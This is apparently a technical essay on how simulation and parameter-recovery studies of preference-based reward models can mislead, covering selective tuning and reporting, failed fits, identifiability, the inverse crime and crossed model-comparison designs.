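Even with the right controls, a researcher may work harder on the new model than on the baseline. Bartoš and colleagues quote the statistician Bradley Efron, who warned that it is easy to cheat inadvertently by putting less effort into "the dull old standard" than into "the exciting new challenger".

In their simulation, Fang and colleagues chose λ, the weight on the anchor labels, from three values. The baselines have no λ and were fitted with one learning rate and one level of weight decay, so the anchor model had three attempts and each baseline had one. Suppose the accuracy of repeated fits of the same model varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best of three fits will then be about 0.4 points better than a single fit on average, if the validation data identify it correctly. That advantage is too small to explain a large improvement,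 but it could change which model comes out ahead when the results are close. Trying three levels of weight decay for each baseline would remove it.

On real data, Fang and colleagues used a single λ and the same learning rate and batch size throughout, so no model got more tuning attempts than another. But identical settings can still favour one model, because a learning rate that suits one training loss may be too high for another. It is fairer to give every model the same number of tuning attempts and let each use its own best settings.

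The selection criterion should also be the same for every model and use only data available to all of them. Loss on held-out votes meets both conditions. If the researcher instead selected each model by its own training loss function, computed on held-out data, anchor labels would help select the anchor model, while the baseline would be selected using votes alone.

The same stopping rule can affect models differently. Stopping after ten rounds without improvement, as in the simulation, could end a Gaussian baseline's training while its spreads are still improving. One way to check is to train every model several times as long and see whether the estimates change.

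### How a useless method came to look good

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023) showed how much these choices matter by inventing a plausible-sounding method that they didn't expect to improve predictions. Their "adaptive importance elastic net" (AINET) is a variant of the elastic net, a regression method that predicts an outcome from many variables and shrinks their coefficients towards zero. AINET shrinks a variable's coefficient less if a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) rates that variable as important.

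They registered a protocol before running the main simulation. The simulation crossed four sample sizes, four ratios of events to variables, four levels of correlation between variables, and three outcome rates. They removed combinations with too few or too many variables, which left 128 scenarios. The competitors were logistic regression, the ordinary elastic net, an existing adaptive elastic net and a random forest. The main measure was the Brier score on 10,000 new observations, and a pilot run showed that 2,000 repetitions would be enough to estimate it precisely.

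AINET performed almost identically to the ordinary elastic net and no better than logistic regression. The only competitor it beat consistently was the adaptive elastic net. Pawel, Kook and Reeve then made three changes:

1. They changed the data-generating process so that only a few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few events per variable.
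2. AINET was still hardly better than the ordinary elastic net, so they removed the elastic net from the comparison. They suggested an excuse that a researcher could give, which is that one simpler method, one more flexible method and one similar method are enough.
3. They reported only the scenarios with few events per variable. A researcher could justify this by saying that journals want short papers, or that AINET was designed for data with many variables.

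AINET now looked like an improvement on established methods. Nobody had faked a result, and each change had a respectable justification, but a reader who saw only the final comparison could not have known what was missing.

### The same practices with reward models

Pawel, Kook and Reeve list 20 questionable practices in the design, execution and reporting of simulations. They stress that researchers rarely intend to mislead, and that many of these practices are normal parts of exploring a method. The trouble comes when researchers report only the results they hoped for. Here is what some of the practices could look like in a study of a Gaussian reward model:

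| Practice | Reward-model version |
|---|---|
| Changing the objective | A study of predicting votes finds no difference, so it becomes a study of recovering s |
| Adapting the data-generating process | The researcher increases the differences in s until the Gaussian model wins |
| Removing a competitor | A Bradley–Terry model with anchor labels does equally well and disappears from the paper |
| Tuning selectively | The researcher searches for the best λ but leaves the baseline at its default settings |
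| Switching the performance measure | The errors in s are large, so the paper reports Spearman correlation instead |
| Changing the rules for failed fits | The researcher drops fits with spreads near zero after seeing that they raise the average error |
| Choosing the number of repetitions | The researcher adds seeds until the new model is significantly ahead |
| Reporting selectively | The paper leaves out the conditions in which all spreads are equal |

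Adding seeds until a difference appears makes false positives more likely, even though more repetitions normally make a study better. Suppose two models are equally good, and a researcher tests for a difference at the 5% level after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seeds, stopping at the first significant result. The researcher will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time. Starting again with more repetitions doesn't fix this if the code uses the same seed, because the new run begins with the same datasets that produced the false result.

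Selective reporting can be a bigger problem. The joke design described earlier has 27 conditions. If two models performed equally well in all of them and the results were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that the new model appeared significantly better in at least one. Reporting only that condition could mislead readers, even if the paper described it in complete detail.

### What happens to failed fits

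Training sometimes fails, for example when the loss becomes infinite, the estimates grow without limit, or the computer runs out of memory. Deleting the failed fits and averaging the rest is the simplest response, but it can make a model's results look better because some of its fits failed.

Suppose a Bradley–Terry model and a Gaussian model are equally accurate. Both have an error of 0.1 on 80 easy datasets and 0.5 on 20 hard ones, so both average 0.18. Now suppose the Gaussian model fails on 15 of the hard datasets. Its average over the remaining 85 is

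(80 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.5) / 85 = 0.12

The Gaussian model now appears about a third more accurate, although it was not better on any dataset and often returned no result.

Few papers give readers enough information to notice this. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 482 simulation studies from four journals. Only 23% mentioned failures or other missing results, 19% reported how often they occurred, and 14% reported how the researchers handled them. Among the 81 studies that gave some indication of their approach, the most common approach was to delete a method's failures and keep the other methods' results for the same datasets, as in the example above.

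Deleting a dataset for every model when any one model fails on it makes the comparison more even but changes the question. In the example, both models would then average 0.12, which describes performance when few datasets are hard. Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues found a case of this when they reanalysed a simulation of methods that correct for publication bias. In one condition, two methods failed 77% of the time. Deleting only their failures left random-effects meta-analysis, an older method, with a false-positive rate of about 2%. Keeping only the 21% of datasets on which every method worked raised that rate to about 7%. The intended rate was 5%, so the method looked too cautious in the first analysis and not cautious enough in the second.

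Mishandling failed model fits in a simulation can influence research for decades. Under a well-known rule, logistic regression needs at least ten events per variable. The simulation behind this rule has more than 8,000 citations, but later work showed that its findings depended on how it handled fits that didn't converge. These failures often happen when the variables predict the outcome perfectly, which makes the best estimate infinite.

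Unanimous votes cause the same problem for reward models. If each judge has a 76% chance of preferring response A, five judges will all agree about 25% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each response would then estimate an infinite reward gap, if it had no other data on the pair. Deleting these pairs would remove mostly unanimous votes for A. A's average vote share among the remaining pairs would fall to 68%, so the researcher would underestimate the gap.

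Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of failures, even when it is zero, and choosing how to handle them based on the study's purpose. If the purpose is to advise developers, the study could replace a failed Gaussian fit with a Bradley–Terry fit to the same votes, since a developer would probably do the same. The resulting score describes the two models combined, so it would be a poor guide to the Gaussian model alone. When several approaches are reasonable, reporting the results under each shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

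### Preregistration and neutral comparisons

Many of these problems arise because researchers make decisions after seeing results. A preregistered protocol fixes the data-generating process, competing methods, tuning, performance measures and handling of failures in advance. In their protocol, Pawel, Kook and Reeve excluded failed fits, promised to report how many there were, and allowed changes to a scenario if more than 10% of its fits failed. They suggest running a small pilot first and publishing dated amendments whenever the plan changes.

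They also have doubts about preregistering simulations. A researcher can run a simulation many times, find a design that gives the desired result, and only then register it, whereas a clinical trial takes years and can't easily be repeated in secret. Simulation research also has no tradition of preregistration and no dedicated registry, and it is unclear whether the benefits seen in other fields will carry over. They still favour preregistration because it makes studies at least somewhat more transparent, especially late-stage studies meant to guide users.

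Another option is blinding, in which a colleague replaces the models' names with letters so that the person analysing the results doesn't know which model is new. This works for predicted votes and reward means, but less well for spreads, because a Bradley–Terry model has none, so the analyst can recognise it.

Another approach is to have someone else make the comparison. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) calls a study neutral if, among other things, it focuses mainly on the comparison and its authors are reasonably neutral. It also warns against using a paper that introduces a new method to judge older methods against each other, since the older methods probably received less attention than the new one. By that standard, Fang and colleagues' results are weak evidence on whether a Gaussian or a Bradley–Terry model is the better preference-only baseline.

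There is some evidence that new methods perform better when their inventors evaluate them. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) tested four methods, each under a design from another study, and three did worse than in their original papers. Four methods with one new design each are too few to estimate how common this is, but a similar swap of designs would be easy to arrange for reward models. The anchor model could train on data from the *ResponseRank* simulations, with grades added, and the ranking method could train on the functions that Fang and colleagues used, with response times added.

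Bartoš and colleagues propose making such exchanges routine through shared collections of simulated datasets. Anyone with a new method would run it on all the existing datasets, and other researchers could contribute new ones. They warn that people may tailor methods to an overall ranking, and they think a benchmark should mainly rule out clearly poor methods rather than name a winner. Their prototype, which covers corrections for publication bias, isn't strictly neutral either, because Bartoš helped develop one of the methods it compares, although other researchers designed all the simulated data. It may be unrealistic to expect much more neutrality in a field as small as reward-model recovery, where most people who understand the methods have worked on one of them.

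## Does successful recovery prove that a model is identifiable?

Successful recovery doesn't prove that a model is identifiable. If a single fitting procedure recovers several different true values from plenty of data, those values must be distinguishable from one another, because values that produce the same votes would also produce the same estimates. But an untested value might fit the data just as well as one of the tested ones. Failed recovery doesn't prove that the model is unidentifiable, since the cause may be too few votes, a nearly flat likelihood, or an optimiser that stopped too early.

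Parameter recovery can succeed even when a model is not identifiable. In a model from *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), each observation comes from a normal distribution with mean θ² and variance 1. The values θ = 1 and θ = −1 produce the same distribution of data, so no amount of data can reveal the sign. But if a researcher tests only positive true values and always starts the optimiser at a positive value, the estimates will be close to the truth and get closer with more data. A reward model with two groups of anonymous judges has a similar ambiguity, because swapping the groups' labels does not change any votes.

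### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the available data determine it well enough. *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) defines practical identifiability using a type of confidence interval. The 95% interval contains every value of the parameter for which the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum after all the other parameters are refitted. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if the likelihood has a single peak but the interval is infinite in at least one direction.

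For example, suppose response A beats response B in 13 of 20 votes. The researcher sets B's mean to 0 and its spread to 1, which fixes the zero and unit of the scale, and wants to estimate A's spread. The table shows how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum at different values of A's spread. The last column assumes 200 votes, with A still winning 65% of them.

| Spread of A | A's mean unknown, 20 votes | A's mean known to be 1, 20 votes | A's mean known to be 1, 200 votes |
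|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 15.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.7 |

When A's mean is unknown, any value of A's spread can be paired with a mean that gives a predicted share of 65%. The likelihood is the same for all these pairs, even with a million votes, so A's spread is structurally non-identifiable.

When A's mean is known, the likelihood peaks at a spread of 2.4. As the spread grows, the predicted share approaches 50%, and 13 wins out of 20 is weak evidence against an even split. The log-likelihood therefore never falls more than 0.91 below its peak at larger spreads, so the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to infinity. More votes can solve this practical problem; with 200, the interval runs from 1.5 to 4.7.

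Raue and colleagues found both kinds of non-identifiability in a model of how a hormone signal reaches a cell's nucleus. Four of its seven parameters were structurally non-identifiable because the measurements were in arbitrary units. Another was practically non-identifiable because the data put a lower limit on its value but no upper one. They then added two hypothetical measurements, one of which supplied an absolute concentration, much as an anchor label supplies a known point on the reward scale. All four parameters became structurally identifiable, although one was still practically non-identifiable.

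*A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) uses a weaker definition of practical identifiability, which requires only that the information matrix can be inverted. This matrix measures how sharply the likelihood curves around the best estimate. By that definition, 20 votes and a known mean would be enough to identify A's spread, even though they can't rule out a spread of 100. The definition by Raue and colleagues is more useful for recovery studies. But even a finite interval can be too wide to be informative, so a study should state the precision it needs.

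Economists have found the same gap between theory and practice in the multinomial probit model, a close relative of the Gaussian reward model. In the probit model, people choose among several options with normally distributed utilities. The model is formally identified, but Keane (1992), in *A Note on Identification in the Multinomial Probit Model*, found its identification "extremely tenuous" without exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that certain variables affect the utility of some options but not others.

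### How an unidentified parameter can seem to be recovered

Suppose three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A researcher fits a Bradley–Terry model to a huge number of votes on each pair and adds a small penalty that pulls the rewards towards zero:

total loss = vote loss + 0.001 × (r_A² + r_B² + r_C²)

The vote loss is the sum of the average losses for the three pairs. Votes determine the gaps between the rewards but not their overall level. The penalty chooses the level, and for any given gaps it is smallest when the rewards average zero. The researcher then moves the true rewards up without changing the gaps:

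| True rewards | Estimated rewards | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.995, 0, −0.995 | 0.005 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.995, 0, −0.995 | 1.005 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 0.995, 0, −0.995 | 5.005 |

The votes are the same in every row, so the estimates are too. The model never learned the level of the rewards. Recovery looks nearly perfect in the first row only because the researcher happened to set the true rewards at the level where the penalty puts the estimates.

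This could happen by accident, because it is natural to choose true rewards that average zero for every prompt, as in the simulation by Fang and colleagues. There, anything in training that pulled each prompt's average estimate towards zero would improve the score for r without any information from the votes.

In a Bayesian model, the prior acts as the penalty. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, warn that an informative prior can make a non-identifiable model easier to fit while hiding its non-identifiability. They recommend using informative priors only when the priors reflect real knowledge.

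Starting values can have the same effect without any penalty. Suppose two responses have true means of 0.5 and −0.5 and spreads of 1, so the better one wins 76% of votes. A researcher trains a Gaussian model by taking small gradient steps directly on the means and spreads, with both means starting at 0:

| Starting spread | Estimated gap | Estimated spread | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 76% |
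| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 76% |
| 2 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 76% |

Training keeps gap² + 4 × spread² constant here, so the final spread is always 89% of the starting spread. A researcher who tried only a starting spread of 1 would report an 11% error and might call it decent recovery.

Numerical approximation can also hide non-identifiability. Some reward models average a logistic function over normal distributions, and software often approximates such averages with random draws. Chiou and Walker (2007), in *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods*, fitted a model with this kind of average to households' choices among five telephone plans. The model has two variances, and the choices identify only their sum. With 2,000 random draws, the software still returned separate estimates, which suggested that tastes were correlated among flat-rate plans but not among metered ones.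 With 5,000 draws, the estimates suggested the opposite. With Halton draws, which cover the distribution more evenly, the problem was still hidden at 1,000 draws but visible at 2,000.

### Testing the model and its likelihood

An algebraic proof is the strongest test of identifiability because it can cover every parameter value and unlimited data. It can't show how much data is enough, and it applies only to the exact model and observations it describes. It is also easy to find one ambiguity, such as a shift and a multiplier shared by the whole dataset, and overlook the separate shifts and multipliers for each prompt.

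Proofs and simulations work well together. Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, proved that an observer's prior beliefs can be confounded with the penalty the observer assigns to errors, and that data from several noise levels can separate them. They used simulations and published data to check that these predictions held in realistic settings.

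The next test is the rank of the information matrix, whose entries are

I_jk = E[(∂ log L / ∂θ_j)(∂ log L / ∂θ_k)]

where L is the likelihood and θ_j and θ_k are two of the parameters. The matrix is singular, meaning it can't be inverted, if some small change to the parameters has no first-order effect on the probabilities of the data. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter value is locally identifiable exactly when the matrix is nonsingular.

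"Locally" means that no equivalent value lies close by, so a model can pass the test even if there is one further away. In the θ² model the information is 4θ², which is 4 at θ = 1, so the model passes there even though θ = −1 fits equally well. Rothenberg also proved that in exponential families, a class of models, no two parameter values are equivalent if the information matrix is nonsingular throughout a convex set containing the parameter space. The Bradley–Terry model with one reward fixed at zero belongs to this class. The Gaussian reward model doesn't, so ruling out distant equivalent values requires another argument.

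The information matrix can also be singular when the model is identifiable. In the θ² model, the information is zero at θ = 0, even though no other θ gives the same data. Something similar happens in the Gaussian reward model when all the true spreads are 1 and each response has its own free mean and spread. Suppose each mean changes from m to m + km²/2 and each spread from 1 to 1 + km, as in the ambiguity in Thurstone's Case IV. To first order in k, no vote share changes, so the matrix is singular however many responses there are.

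With four evenly spaced responses, votes can still just barely rule out nearby alternatives. When the parameters are adjusted to offset the change as closely as possible, the vote shares differ by an amount proportional to k⁴. Random error in a vote share shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving the error in k takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many votes. A recovery study would probably fail here even though the parameters are locally identifiable.

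A profile likelihood fixes one parameter at a series of values and refits the others at each value, as in the table of spreads for A. It can follow a long, curved ridge, whereas the information matrix measures curvature at only one point. With 20 votes and a known mean, a 95% interval based on curvature would put A's spread below 6.5, although the data provide no upper limit. Wieland and colleagues prefer profile likelihoods for this reason.

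Profiles depend on the optimiser, though. Local minima caused sudden jumps in some of those calculated by Raue and colleagues, and a profile can also miss an equivalent answer outside the range it covers. For a neural network, each point might require a full training run. Training on the exact vote probabilities instead of simulated votes makes the result easier to interpret because it removes sampling noise. If the profile is still perfectly flat, the problem is structural.

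### Testing by simulation

Recovery studies are a natural test of practical identifiability, and some researchers use them only for that. *Identifiability and model misspecification for modelling recurrent infections* checks structural identifiability with symbolic algebra, then practical identifiability by simulating data and refitting the models. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) simulates 1,000 datasets at each of four levels of measurement error, from 1% to 20%. Simulations can also give evidence about structural identifiability if researchers design them to expose a failure.

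The most direct way to show that a model is not identifiable is to simulate from two different sets of true parameters that produce the same observations. For example, conditions 7 and 9 of the joke design produce identical votes, although the true ratio of spreads is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Any method that starts the same way must return the same estimate for both. On a log scale the true ratios are 0 and 0.69, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 0.35 in one of the two conditions. This proves that the model is not identifiable, but the researcher has to find such a pair first, and one may exist even if the search fails.

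Changing the prior, the penalty and the starting values is easier because the researcher doesn't need to know which truths are equivalent. Different estimates with the same vote loss suggest a flat direction, while different losses suggest that the optimiser sometimes fails. Since weight decay can make wrong estimates agree, the researcher should also try at least one prior or penalty centred far from the truth.

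Finally, the researcher can check whether the error falls towards zero as the amount of data grows. For a well-behaved identifiable parameter, quadrupling the data roughly halves the error. In the example with true rewards of 6, 5 and 4, the error stays at about 5 however many votes there are.

Checking whether error shrinks as the data grow can mislead in both directions. The error can shrink even if the parameter isn't identifiable, as in the θ² model with positive starting values. It can also level off when the parameter is identifiable, because a penalty that grows in proportion to the data keeps biasing the estimates. A consistent estimator is one that converges on the truth as data accumulate. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) note in *Identification* that unidentified parameters can't be consistently estimated, but that some identified models have no consistent estimator either.

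### Can a better prior rescue a weak experiment?

In *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, Spektor and Kellen (2018) tested a proposal to improve recovery by using estimates from earlier participants as a prior. The simulated participants made 100 choices between two options and learned from the rewards they received. Spektor and Kellen fitted four learning models, with two to four parameters each. For each model, they drew 1,000 sets of true values from a population that matched the prior and another 1,000 from a uniform population.

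They measured recovery by r², the squared correlation between true and estimated parameter values. Averaged over both populations and over fits with and without the prior, r² ranged from 0.05 to 0.48 depending on the parameter. The prior improved recovery in some cases and worsened it in others. Recovery was this poor even though the optimiser's starting points came from the true population, an advantage a researcher with real data wouldn't have.

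Changing the experiment helped more reliably. Spektor and Kellen showed this with the simplest model, which has a learning rate and a parameter for how consistently a person picks the better option. This time they used a Bayesian fit with uniform priors. The interval widths are averages for 95% intervals, as a share of the range the model allows:

| Design | r², learning rate | r², choice consistency | Interval width, learning rate | Interval width, choice consistency |
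|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 choices between two options | 0.83 | 0.52 | 42% | 67% |
| 200 choices | 0.91 | 0.62 | 30% | 58% |
| Four options | 0.88 | 0.61 | 34% | 60% |
| Feedback on unchosen options too | 0.90 | 0.64 | 30% | 58% |

Even with 2,000 choices, the average interval for choice consistency covered a third of the range. This is likely because highly consistent people almost always pick the option they currently think is better, so being even more consistent would barely change their choices. Reward models have the same difficulty with nearly unanimous votes.

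Spektor and Kellen also tested a fully Bayesian version of the proposal on a model of whether people accept or reject gambles. In one experiment, even when the prior matched the true population, r² was about 0.75 for loss aversion, 0.42 for the curvature of utility and 0.07 for choice consistency. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 57% to 66% of the time. They conclude that Bayesian methods don't automatically solve non-identifiability problems.

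That conclusion is reasonable, but the low coverage probably has a different cause. When the true values are drawn from the prior, 95% intervals from a correct posterior contain them 95% of the time on average, even if the data are uninformative. The shortfall therefore suggests a computational error, perhaps a sampler that failed to explore a long ridge, which simulation-based calibration would probably have detected. The gambling results are therefore weaker evidence against informative priors than the learning results are.

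### One model, three sets of questions

Recovery can depend more on the questions asked than on the model. Researchers tested 11 models of how people choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, using the questions from three earlier experiments. For each model and experiment, they took 100 sets of parameter values from fits to real participants, simulated 100 sets of answers from each, and refitted the model.

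The two simplest discounting models each have a parameter for choice consistency and a discount rate, which describes how quickly a payment loses value as it is delayed. With 27 standard questions, the correlations between the true and estimated parameters ranged from 0.33 to 0.51. With 380 questions covering a wide range of amounts and delays, they ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. With 300 questions tailored to each participant, the models no longer recovered the discount rate. One likely reason is that, on two of the three types of tailored question, most participants chose the same option at least 85% of the time. A researcher who used only the tailored questions might have concluded that the discount rate wasn't identifiable, when the questions were the more likely problem.

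Two of the 11 models are the same model written with different parameters. One version has parameters α and β, and the other replaces β with the ratio β/α. With the 380 questions, every correlation in the first version was above 0.7, but the correlation for the ratio in the second was about 0.46. Rewriting a model this way can therefore change how well a recovery study appears to go, even though it can't change whether unlimited data would determine the model's parameters.

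## Do recovery results carry over to real preference data?

Successful recovery doesn't show that a reward model will work on real preference data. When the same model generates and fits the votes, the study tests whether the fitting procedure works if every assumption is true, not whether the assumptions are true of people. A Gaussian reward model could recover r and s almost perfectly from simulated votes and still estimate them badly from real ones, for instance if judges favour whichever response they read first.

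### The inverse crime

Researchers who reconstruct hidden objects from indirect measurements use the term "inverse crime" for testing a method on data simulated with the same model the method inverts. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) traces the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warned that this makes the inversion trivial and wanted simulated data to come from a solver with "no connection" to the one under test.

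Other fields have practical versions of this advice. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements, recommends simulating on a much finer mesh than the reconstruction uses. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains on simulated waves from one numerical solver and tests on waves from less accurate ones. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that the inverse crime extends to noise and recommends adding non-Gaussian noise. By that standard, a study of a Gaussian reward model that keeps normally distributed utilities still commits the inverse crime, even if it changes the random seed or the neural network.

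Wirgin defends the practice because it can expose ambiguity. If a researcher tries to locate a mirror from one reflected wave, infinitely many positions fit the data perfectly, even with the correct model. A second wave at a different frequency can identify the true position. Similarly, a reward model that can't recover s when its assumptions are true is unlikely to do so when they are false, so failing an ideal test is more informative than passing it.

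*Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) acknowledges that it arguably commits the inverse crime, which is testing methods on data simulated under the same assumptions they use. It argues that the ranking of its methods should still hold under a different simulator, and finds that it does when the simulated blur varies. This defence is weaker for the simulation by Fang and colleagues. Their Gaussian models make the same assumption about utilities that was used to generate the votes, but the Bradley–Terry baseline doesn't, so a different simulator could change the ranking.

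### Two theories of what people judge

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested two theories on simulated choices and then on people. Their judges compare short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. Under the partial-return theory, people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Under the regret theory, they prefer the clip whose moves were closer to the best possible ones:

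regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the highest total reward the van could still earn from a position. (This version applies when moves have no random effects.)

Suppose each move has a reward of −1, arriving earns nothing extra, and the van starts five moves from its destination, so V(start) is −5. In the first clip, the van makes two moves towards the destination, and in the second, two moves away. Both clips have a reward of −2. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. Partial return predicts an even split, while regret predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip. Both theories use the logistic function to turn differences into votes, so they differ only in what they assume people judge.

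In the simulated test, Knox and colleagues used each theory to generate choices in 100 random grids, then learned a reward function from those choices with a model that assumed the same theory. They computed the best way to drive under the learned rewards and scored it with the true ones, on a scale where random driving scores 0, perfect driving scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. The regret model reached that level in more grids at every dataset size. This suggests that regret-based choices would be more useful for learning rewards if people made them, but the test can't show whether people do, because its choices were simulated.

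To find out, Knox and colleagues taught people the game, with rewards expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The table shows how well each theory predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to, measured by cross-entropy (lower is better).

| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Free weights on start, reward and end | 0.548 |

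The last model fits a weight to each part of a clip. Regret implies weights of −1 for the value of the starting position, 1 for the reward and 1 for the value of the final position. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest was 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People behaved more as the regret theory predicts, but gave the starting position only about half the expected weight. Fitting each theory only to its own simulated choices could not have shown how people weight these parts.

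With only the first 1,437 human choices, the partial-return model always learned rewards that led to worse driving than random moves. Under that model, changing the reward for every move from −1 to +1 doesn't affect choices between clips of equal length, so those choices can't show which reward is right. But the change makes driving around forever better than arriving. Knox and colleagues collected extra comparisons to help the partial-return model, including clips that ended at different times. With the full dataset, both models learned near-optimal driving.

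This study could check real people's choices against known rewards because the researchers had taught them those rewards. A similar experiment with chatbots could give annotators a scoring guide with points for accuracy, brevity and so on. It would test how people turn values into choices, but it wouldn't reveal their own values.

### Getting people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to change how people choose between clips. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of moving people towards a chosen preference model: displaying each clip's partial return or regret, training people to calculate it, and changing the question. Instead of the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes (for partial return) or which reflected better decision-making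 (for regret).

| Intervention | Target theory | People (treated / control) | Votes closer to target? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
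| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Showing people the number requires knowing the true rewards, so that method is only a proof of concept. The other two methods are practical, although the groups were small and the judgements in the last column are based on comparing performance curves by eye. Training people to use partial return made their votes fit the theory but made the learned rewards worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the theory's identifiability problems. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question reworded to promote a third theory significantly shifted people towards regret instead.

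The three theories mostly coincide when people judge single chatbot answers, so these interventions wouldn't transfer directly. The general idea could, for example by telling annotators to ignore length or by defining what "excellent" means. But such instructions could also lead annotators to ignore something people care about, so that the votes fit the reward model better but represent people less well. Researchers can check for this in the delivery game, where they know the rewards, but not with chatbot answers.

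### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, a researcher generates data from each candidate model and fits every model to each dataset. The usual recovery study covers only the cases where the fitted model is the one that generated the data.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, generated choices from regret and fitted the partial-return model to them. The fitted "reward" then approximates how much worse each move is than the best one available. Using it as a reward often does little harm, and performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs from that of choosing the move with the highest fitted value. But doing so can create an arbitrary bias towards ending the task or never ending it. A crossed study should therefore score both parameters and behaviour, since a model can produce good behaviour even though its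 parameters don't mean what their names suggest.

Crossed designs can also test whether a researcher could tell which model is right. Wilson and Collins simulated five models of how people choose between two slot machines, from random button-pressing (model 1) to a combination of learning and habit (model 5). They fitted all five models to every dataset and selected the best with a score that penalises extra parameters. They repeated this 100 times and put the results in a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that each model fits best, given the model that generated the data. Model 1 was the best fit for all the datasets it generated, but model 5 was the best fit for only 30% of its own.

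With real data, the researcher knows which model fits best and wants to know which one generated the data. The inversion matrix gives that probability, using Bayes' rule:

P(model i generated the data | model j fits best) = C_ij p_i / Σₖ C_kj p_k

Here C_ij is the confusion-matrix entry for data generated by model i and best fit by model j, and p_i is the prior probability of model i. With equal priors, when model 1 fit best, there was only a 54% chance that it had generated the data, because simpler models were often the best fit to data from more complex ones. The chance was highest, at 97%, for model 5, which was the hardest to recover.

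These probabilities depend on the priors. If only 5% of people pressed buttons at random and the rest were evenly divided among the other four models, model 1 would have about a 20% chance of being right when it won. The probabilities also depend on the simulated parameters, since the models were much easier to tell apart when choices were less noisy. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating parameter values similar to those fitted to real data.

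Reward models can be very hard to distinguish. In the earlier example with three equally spaced responses, the Bradley–Terry model and a Gaussian model with equal spreads differ by only one percentage point, on how often the best response beats the worst. Both models have two free reward gaps, so neither gets a larger penalty for complexity. The table gives the approximate chance that the model that generated the votes also fits them best:

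| Votes on each pair | Chance that the right model wins |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% |

With 100 votes per pair, choosing the better-fitting model is little more reliable than tossing a coin. Pooling many prompts would help, but only if the same formula holds for all of them. A confusion matrix also covers only the models in the study, so the best-fitting one may still be wrong.

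### A missing bias term

Leaving a seemingly unimportant factor out of a model can make its estimates of other parameters less accurate. Wilson and Collins simulated learners who favoured one side of the screen, then fitted a learning model with and without a term for that bias. Without the term, the model recovered the learning rate and the choice-consistency parameter much less accurately because it treated the bias as random noise.

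Annotators who favour the first response they read would cause a similar problem. Suppose A's mean reward is 1 higher than B's, both have s = 1, and being shown first adds 1 to a response's utility. A wins 92% of votes when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If the order is random, A wins 71% overall, instead of the 76% it would win without the order effect. A Gaussian model with the correct gap but no term for order would estimate both spreads at 1.27 instead of 1, and more votes wouldn't correct the error. Adding the term would, and the order is easy to record.

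### Violations worth simulating

Recent simulations often include noise or a wrong model, but these test different things. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless labels. This tests heavy noise, but the noise still follows the Bradley–Terry model. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) uses that model in three scenarios and violates it in a fourth.

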